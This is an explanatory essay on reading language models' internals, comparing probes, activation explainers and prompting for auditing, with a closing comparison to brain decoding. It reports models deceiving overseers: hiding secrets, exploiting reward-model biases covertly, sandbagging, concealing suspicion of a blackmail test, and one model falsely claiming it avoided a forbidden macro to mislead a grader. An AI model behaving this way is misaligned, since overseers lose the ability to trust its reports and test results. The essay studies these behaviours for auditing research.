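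The descriptions also sound like thoughts partly because of how training began. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers started with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical blog post, argues that each description therefore partly reflects Opus's idea of how a model's thoughts should sound. A penalty for moving too far from this starting point helps preserve the style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce biases they haven't measured.

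### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description could change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned one. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a vector $\Delta$. They then added $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

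$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings made little sense.

This confirms that the vector influences the rhyme, but adding a vector for "mouse" might make a model write about mice regardless of what it had planned. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token from the formula and altered that token's activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with a random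 vector.

The behaviour in this experiment was fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected whether the model chose odd or even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. Such edits show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a change that the model responds to, but not that the verbaliser found the original sentence in the activation. The reward formula was in the prompt, so a verbaliser that had only recovered the prompt's text could have mentioned it too.

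### Made-up details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One description from the couplet experiment quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

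Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more reliable about the general subject than about names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

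These findings all come from statements about the input, which the researchers could compare with the text. They can't check that way whether the model suspected something or had a plan. If the verbaliser makes up a white jacket, it could also make up a suspicion, and repetition might not help if every description contained the same plausible guess. Anthropic therefore treats the descriptions as leads and looks for independent evidence. For example, after descriptions of an English conversation repeatedly mentioned Russian, its researchers found faulty training examples that could explain the references.

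The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a trained explainer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, improved on the logit lens by allowing for the changes that later layers make to a vector. Their Jacobian lens uses

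$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The fraction stands for a table of how much a tiny change to each entry of the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change each entry of the final vector at position $t'$. Position $t'$ can be $t$ or any later position, so the lens includes words the model might say later. The researchers average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes most of what is specific to one context and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

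For example, suppose that in the final layer $(1, 0)$ raises the score of "Paris" and $(0, 1)$ raises the score of "Warsaw", but that the layers between an earlier layer and the final one swap the two entries. The vector $(1, 0)$ in the earlier layer then makes the model more likely to say "Warsaw". The logit lens would give "Paris" for this vector, while the Jacobian lens applies the swap first and gives "Warsaw".

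The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. It never made up more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test its importance, they split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the remainders at the same strength. The smaller effect disappeared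 when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

So the model's ability to name a concept seems to depend on a small part of how it represents that concept. The method guarantees some link with naming, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. But the J-space also affects reasoning that never appears in the output. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarises the study, Claude answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered "6".

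Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. When researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently, recalled simple facts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all ability to reason in several steps. In another experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, so the information that the text was Spanish must also have been somewhere the swap didn't reach.

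A complete list of the words in the J-space would therefore leave out much of what a model uses. Probes and sparse autoencoders might still be able to read the rest, since they aren't limited to directions that promote words. The lens is approximate, covers only concepts that a single token can express, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the published results come from Anthropic's models, though Neel Nanda has replicated some of them on a model with public weights.

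The lens ranks words by a fixed calculation, so it can't produce an invented detail such as a white jacket, but somebody still has to interpret the words. In one test, Claude was told to think about citrus fruit while copying out a sentence about an old painting, and the lens ranked "orange" first. A researcher who didn't know about the instruction could easily have taken "orange" for a colour in the painting.

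### Questioning the explainer

Anyone who uses an activation oracle is still typing a question and reading a reply, but from a different model, so many of the problems with asking remain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into question-answering oracles, simple changes of wording raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

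Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can answer yes just because the question suggests it, while a verbaliser gets no such clue. This is an advantage, but the description still depends on other choices, such as which layer is read. A concept that appears in descriptions from one layer may be missing from another.

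Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under audit can make the oracle worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. The clearest results came from copies that were trained only on the secret-word game and would give hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named these copies' secret words 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

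The drop from 94% to 71% suggests some general damage, but the further drop to 35% is specific to the word. The researchers also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the opposite. A plausible explanation is that each oracle learned to treat its secret as background, because the secret was present in the activations throughout training but was hardly ever the answer to a question.

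This was a small experiment with one base model and five words. With models that had learned to refuse to reveal their secret, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another. Bersia and Gaintseva also didn't test natural language autoencoders, which may or may not develop the same problem when trained on the model they describe.

The blind spot was hard to detect from the oracles' replies, which often gave the wrong word with confidence. Bersia and Gaintseva had to examine the oracles' own activations to find out what had happened. Probes could still identify the secret word from those activations far more often than chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18–23 made the oracles more likely to output it.

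## When does looking inside find what asking misses?

When an activation oracle names a model's secret word, a few well-chosen prompts might have revealed the same word with less effort. To learn what access to a model's internals adds, researchers have to try both approaches on the same models and count the successes. Several groups have now done this, and asking has often worked better.

### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

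Looking inside did better on plain facts, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found with three ordinary open models. They needed a definition of knowledge that would apply both to a model's output and to its activations, so they defined it as the ability to rank answers. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge by that method is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

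$$K(q;S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

The bold 1 stands for 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The correct answers were "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the wrong ones were "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B had a 76% probability of writing "BMW". "Volvo" came second, at 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses" came last. "Volvo" therefore ranked above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised $K$ to 5/8. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, which raised it to 8/8.

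The probe was less certain than that score suggests. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 47% and "Volvo" only 8%, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 6.5%. If it had been used to accept or reject each answer, it would have rejected all six.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. The probe, trained on other questions, beat every score based on the models' outputs, for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

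However, the researchers had to supply that answer. The probe could pick out "Volvo Buses" from a list, but it couldn't supply the name if the list lacked it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among answers a model had produced, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the lists would have raised it to 32%. So most of the possible improvement depended on already knowing the right answers, which the researchers did and an ordinary user wouldn't.

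A better prompt might also have brought out some of the missing answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems to be available only inside a model may just need the right context, and reasoning before answering helped their models recall many facts. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in a single wording, so 1,000 failures show only that the model practically never gives the answer to that prompt.

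### An answer lost at the last step

Knowledge that seems hidden until a probe finds it is sometimes already in the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions followed, and the other half contained a small change that made them wrong. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964, where guessing would give 0.5.

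The replies concealed a difference that was still present one step earlier. The model computes a score for "YES" and a score for "NO", and its answer depends on the margin between them:

$$m = \mathrm{score}(\text{YES}) - \mathrm{score}(\text{NO}), \qquad \text{answer YES if } m > 0$$

Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions, and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. All four are above zero, so the model outputs "YES" every time. If we instead count only margins above 3.5 as "YES", every answer is right.

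Qwen's margins behaved similarly, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold, which requires only output probabilities, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mostly by bringing the margins back to around zero. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

The probe added even less in larger models. Its advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 to 0.008 in a model with 8 billion weights. That model's written answers were still a poor guide to its ability, but this was because it wrote neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 replies.

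Part of the probe's success also came from the wording of the conclusions. When the researchers left out the premises, the AUROC for the small model was still 0.817, so the probe could often identify a wrong conclusion from its wording alone. They removed this clue in a second task, in which the model read directions for moving around a grid and had to judge whether a stated end point was right. On short routes, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587, a bigger gap than in the logic task. On longer routes, neither did much better than guessing, which suggests that the model hadn't computed the end point.

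Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their experiments support this for checking logic, but a misplaced threshold can't explain the results for plain facts. Gekhman and colleagues' $K$ depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. They also compared their probe with output probabilities, not just written answers. Neither study tested a model with more than 9 billion weights, so the gap in recalling facts might also shrink in larger models.

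### Secrets a model uses but denies

The models in the studies above weren't hiding anything, but in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One family gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed a coded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but wouldn't reveal the instruction. The third gave advice suited to one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tried various techniques on these models and gave the results to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret.

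The most effective techniques in all three settings were black-box. The researchers wrote the opening of a reply and let the model continue it, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. When prompts asked for the secret directly, the guesser using these techniques correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The techniques did much worse with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it, but combining them with other techniques helped. They also require more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows.

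The white-box techniques, which included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, generally helped the guesser, but less. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, in which case its activations may not represent the secret. The white-box techniques gave clearer results on ordinary requests that required the model to use what it knew. So the best prompt for recording activations may be quite different from the best prompt for reading replies. Someone recording activations could learn more from a request for health advice than from "What is my gender?"

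### Finding a hidden aim

The auditors only had to find a secret word, and they knew what kind of secret to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues set a harder problem. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an academic study of 52 such mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these supposed preferences with users and to hide that it was doing so.

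Four teams of people with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task had always depended on access to the training data, so the result may not be a success for interpretability. Anyone who could search the data could find the invented study.

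A later experiment by Bricken and colleagues, with AI agents in place of the human teams, suggests that even the white-box tools relied on the data. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

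Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. They trained one for the model on general text and gave it to an agent that could otherwise only talk to the model. Such agents sometimes found the hidden objective. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then read descriptions of the activations identifying this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained without the invented documents again did not reliably help. Its features identified chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting the model's habits.

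This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can find what asking misses, but there are reasons for caution. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. It might have identified the chocolate from the activations and filled in the rest from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training brought out knowledge the model already had, which makes the method partly a form of elicitation by fine-tuning.

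The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor studying a new model wouldn't have that earlier research to guide the choice. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours white-box tools.

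When agents could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without any other tool, and adding the autoencoder didn't help. Surprisingly, they did worse with the complete training data. They seemed to assume that bad behaviour must come from the later stages of training, so they spent most of their searches there.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

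Testing tools on one model can't establish which ones work in general, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation. Combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

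With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box and raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used prepared openings, text for the model to continue, or conversations in which the model wrote the user's part. In each case, another language model produced varied prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so the benefit seems to have come from asking many different questions.

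White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. With models that had the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. One tool, which changed a model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

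How much looking inside helps can depend heavily on the hidden behaviour. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Other models gave nothing but praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with those, but when the models had to write the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

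The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming tests, and its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tools, so the results for white-box methods may improve.

### Failing on purpose

Deliberate failure, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch than a secret because honest models give wrong answers too. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a model that did badly on purpose could end up with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams that the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators used to study sandbagging.

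One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed as well as they could but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so it classified only one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

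Questioning failed because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes for deception worked better, giving the right signal for one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to the honest models' odd habits, and the investigators had trouble deciding when to trust them.

In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test, which exposed the one the investigators had missed. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the investigators still misclassified three of the five. Training on examples from a different test didn't work.

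So neither asking nor looking inside reliably identified the sandbaggers, but a little training brought out what they could do. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to know a model's abilities. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution, but warn that a model with its own reasons to fail might resist it more than these did. They also note that detection rates based on one team of investigators and a handful of models aren't reliable.

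### Suspecting a test and not saying so

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention the test in its written reasoning. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

In one of its tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

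To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript in 16 evaluations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of those tokens did. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those ten the model never put any suspicion into words. Only on the blackmail test did it write down suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. For comparison, they examined 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using a coding tool. Two showed signs of awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

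Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measurement changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They compared evaluations with real conversations, rewrote test questions to sound more natural, and added or subtracted a vector for "this is a test" in the activations. Measured awareness generally moved in the expected direction, although some differences for the rewritten questions were too small to be reliable.

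These checks support the measurement but don't rule out another explanation. Comparing real conversations with tests and rewriting the questions both change the text, so a verbaliser that had only recovered the text could pass both checks. Adding a vector avoids that problem, but it inserts the idea of a test into the activations. It therefore shows that the verbaliser can detect the idea, not that the model normally has it. The checks also don't show that suspicion made the model refuse to blackmail the engineer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measurement is useful for comparisons, not that 20% measured awareness means the model is 20% confident it is being tested.

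The baseline in this case was also weak, since the researchers compared the descriptions only with what the model volunteered. They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test might work too. They prefer the descriptions because a follow-up question could give the model an idea it hadn't considered, and a deceptive model could lie.

Anthropic found a more worrying case in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions prohibited a programming shortcut called a macro. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. According to descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead a grader, but the model wrote nothing about this. Anyone who read the script could have found the false statement. The descriptions added a motive, which is the hardest part to verify.

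In another case, Anthropic rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool and reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it saw the tool's result. Circuit tracing, a quite different method, supported this part of the finding by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question.

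### Trained secrets and natural ones

The studies of plain facts, logic and test awareness used models that nobody had trained to hide anything. In the other studies, the researchers planted what the auditors had to find. Planting it is the surest way to know the right answer, but it could make the search unusually easy or hard.

Training on a few narrow examples can leave traces throughout a model's activations. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained almost entirely on examples related to the secret word, and white-box methods did unrealistically well at finding it. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, which removed this false advantage. A secret learned gradually over several stages of training might be more spread out and harder to find.

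Black-box methods may also benefit from the training. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to refuse questions about its secret, then writing the start of its reply for it, so that it skips the refusal, puts it in a situation the training didn't cover. A model with its own reasons for hiding something might keep the secret even then.

Models from these experiments can also be harder to audit than ordinary ones. Taylor and colleagues' first team was trying to defeat the investigators, and its models had learned to fail without writing out their reasoning about it, which ruled out one of the easiest ways to catch them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although the groups had the same planted behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary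 chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Because training can affect the results this much, it's hard to predict which tools would work on a model that accidentally learned to conceal something.

These experiments also cover few kinds of model. The main AuditBench results, the sandbagging game and the coded-instruction experiment all used versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The table below gives the best results for each approach, but the figures in different rows measure different things.

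| Kind of knowledge | Best black-box result | Best white-box result | Models trained for the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | The model's own judgement of whether an answer is true ranked answers best | A probe's ranking score was 40% higher on average | No |
| Whether a conclusion follows (smallest model) | AUROC of 0.887 from output probabilities | AUROC of 0.964 from a probe | No |
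| Concealed facts | Over 90% success in two of three settings | Usually better than replies alone, but less effective than the best black-box methods | Yes |
| Planted behaviours (AuditBench) | 58.0% success | Below 51.6% | Yes |
| Hidden aim | No reliable success without training data | Some success without training data, using a natural language autoencoder | Yes |
| Deliberate failure | Missed a sandbagger and raised many false alarms | Probes detected one sandbagger but also raised false alarms; fine-tuning on one example restored full performance | Yes |
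| Unspoken suspicion of a test | Written suspicion above 5% on 1 of 16 evaluations | Measured suspicion above 5% on 10 of 16 | No |

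## Does the comparison with a brain scan hold?

Keller's comparison covers both living and dead brains, which pose different problems. Synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another, are roughly like weights because learning changes their strength. Neurons signal by firing, or sending brief electrical pulses, which is roughly like a network's activations. A dead brain therefore has the rough equivalent of weights but not of activations. The experiments that newspapers call mind reading all measure activity in living people, so they provide evidence only about living brains. The evidence about dead brains comes from connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their synapses.

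### Reading a living brain

Researchers can now use brain scans to recover some of what a person is hearing, seeing or silently saying. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. It decoded stories that people heard or imagined, and silent films they watched. The decoder needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person. Because fMRI is too slow to follow single words, a language model proposed likely wordings and the decoder kept those that best fitted the scan.

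Researchers often score decoded text by its word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words in the true text}}$$

Andy Matuschak's notes on the preprint by Tang and colleagues give a word error rate of 92–94%, but he points out that this figure is misleading because the decoder aims for the gist. When a narrator said she hadn't known whether to scream, cry or run away, the decoded version had her starting to scream and cry. Tang and colleagues also found that the decoder worked only if the person cooperated, both during training and during use.

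In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used brain scans to decode what people saw in short videos. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the experiments. Horikawa collected 20 written captions for each video and used a language model to turn them into vectors. He then trained a linear decoder, much like a probe with many outputs, to predict a video's vector from a scan. To describe a new video, he started with a meaningless placeholder and had a second language model suggest words to add or replace. He kept the versions whose vectors were closest to the one predicted from the scan, and repeated the process 100 times.

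When he used these descriptions to pick the right video out of 100, he was correct about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing. When people closed their eyes and recalled a video, descriptions from the best participants' scans identified it almost 40% of the time. These figures come from scans averaged over five repetitions, although single scans also gave some usable descriptions.

As with activation explainers, the language models could have supplied part of the result. Nothing in them indicated which video a person was watching, so the information that identified it must have come from the scan. It is harder to tell where the sentence structure came from, since a language model tends to produce sensible sentences whatever its input. When Horikawa trained decoders on captions with the words in random order, the output was also incoherent, so the language model alone didn't account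 for the structure. But he can't rule out a bias towards familiar scenes. His videos came from the web, and it isn't clear that the method would work for an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog. He calls the output a translation rather than a pure readout of the brain.

Electrodes in the brain give a much more precise signal. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from four people who had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or a degenerative disease. When the participants imagined saying a word, the activity in parts of the motor cortex looked like a weaker version of the activity when they tried to say it aloud. Three of them imagined saying whole sentences from a screen while a decoder turned the activity into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was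 between 14% and 33%. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%.

The participants were repeating sentences the researchers had given them, whereas Keller was talking about a person's own thoughts. Kunz and colleagues also tried to decode some thoughts of that kind. While two participants counted coloured shapes, a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on, although nobody had told the participants to count in words. The researchers also asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but its sentences were mostly gibberish. Better electrodes might improve this, although Kunz and colleagues note that private thought may not always take the form of definite words.

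Even single words are hard to decode without surgery. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used electrical and magnetic recordings, taken from outside the head, of 723 people reading or listening to a total of five million words. The decoder chose the right word out of 50 about 20% of the time, compared with 39.5% for an earlier implant. Its accuracy kept improving with more data. *Brain-CLIPLM* argues that electrical recordings from the scalp are better suited to recovering a few key words, from which a language model can write a sentence, than to recovering the sentence itself. Inner speech is harder still, partly because there is no outward sign of when it starts, as *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* points out.

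So Keller could now learn something by looking into Peterson's living brain, but he would need Peterson's cooperation and either surgery or many hours of scanning. He would learn mostly what Peterson was watching, hearing or deliberately saying to himself. He would also have to do a lot of asking first, because all these decoders learned from recordings made while the researchers knew what the person was seeing, hearing or trying to say.

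### Running a dead fly's brain

Researchers have done to a fruit fly roughly what Keller imagined doing to Peterson. From electron microscope images of a fly's brain, they mapped more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simulation. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ and an input $g_i$, which change according to

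$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\mathrm{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

The first equation makes the voltage follow the input and drift back to its resting value of −52 millivolts when the input stops. The second makes the input fade. When neuron $j$ fires, it changes $g_i$ by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse it has on neuron $i$. The change is positive or negative depending on the chemical that neuron $j$ is thought to release. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires and resets. With the researchers' values of 20 milliseconds for $T$ and 5 for $\tau$, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

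The researchers took almost all of these numbers from earlier experiments and adjusted only the 0.275. Activating the simulated neurons that sense sugar always triggered a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, that motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues also activated 106 types of neuron in the simulation, one at a time, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them moved it. The simulation was therefore right for 95% of the types. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%, although it would have missed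 the ten types that the simulation correctly identified as moving the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were right, or 84% without this experiment.

One correct prediction was surprising because researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to slightly salty food. In the simulation, activating these neurons made feeding less likely, and the same happened in real flies.

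The errors also had recognisable causes. Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something activates it, so the simulation misses cases where one neuron works by quieting another that is normally active. It also leaves out the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. One type of neuron important for feeding in real flies had little effect in the simulation, and a further experiment suggested that these neurons rely on such signals.

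A wiring diagram shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron reacts. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to estimate these properties. They built a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from maps of the fly's visual system. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, one of the functions of this part of the brain.

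The trained networks' predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. When Lappalainen and colleagues chose the 734 numbers at random instead, the networks still predicted which neurons respond to light and which to dark, but they were poor at predicting which neurons respond to a particular direction of motion. To predict that well, the researchers needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was wired.

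Even the wiring and the task together did not always determine how a neuron would respond. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks and looked at one type of neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies. In some networks it responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in the rest to no particular direction. The networks that matched the fly were also the best at detecting motion, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups.

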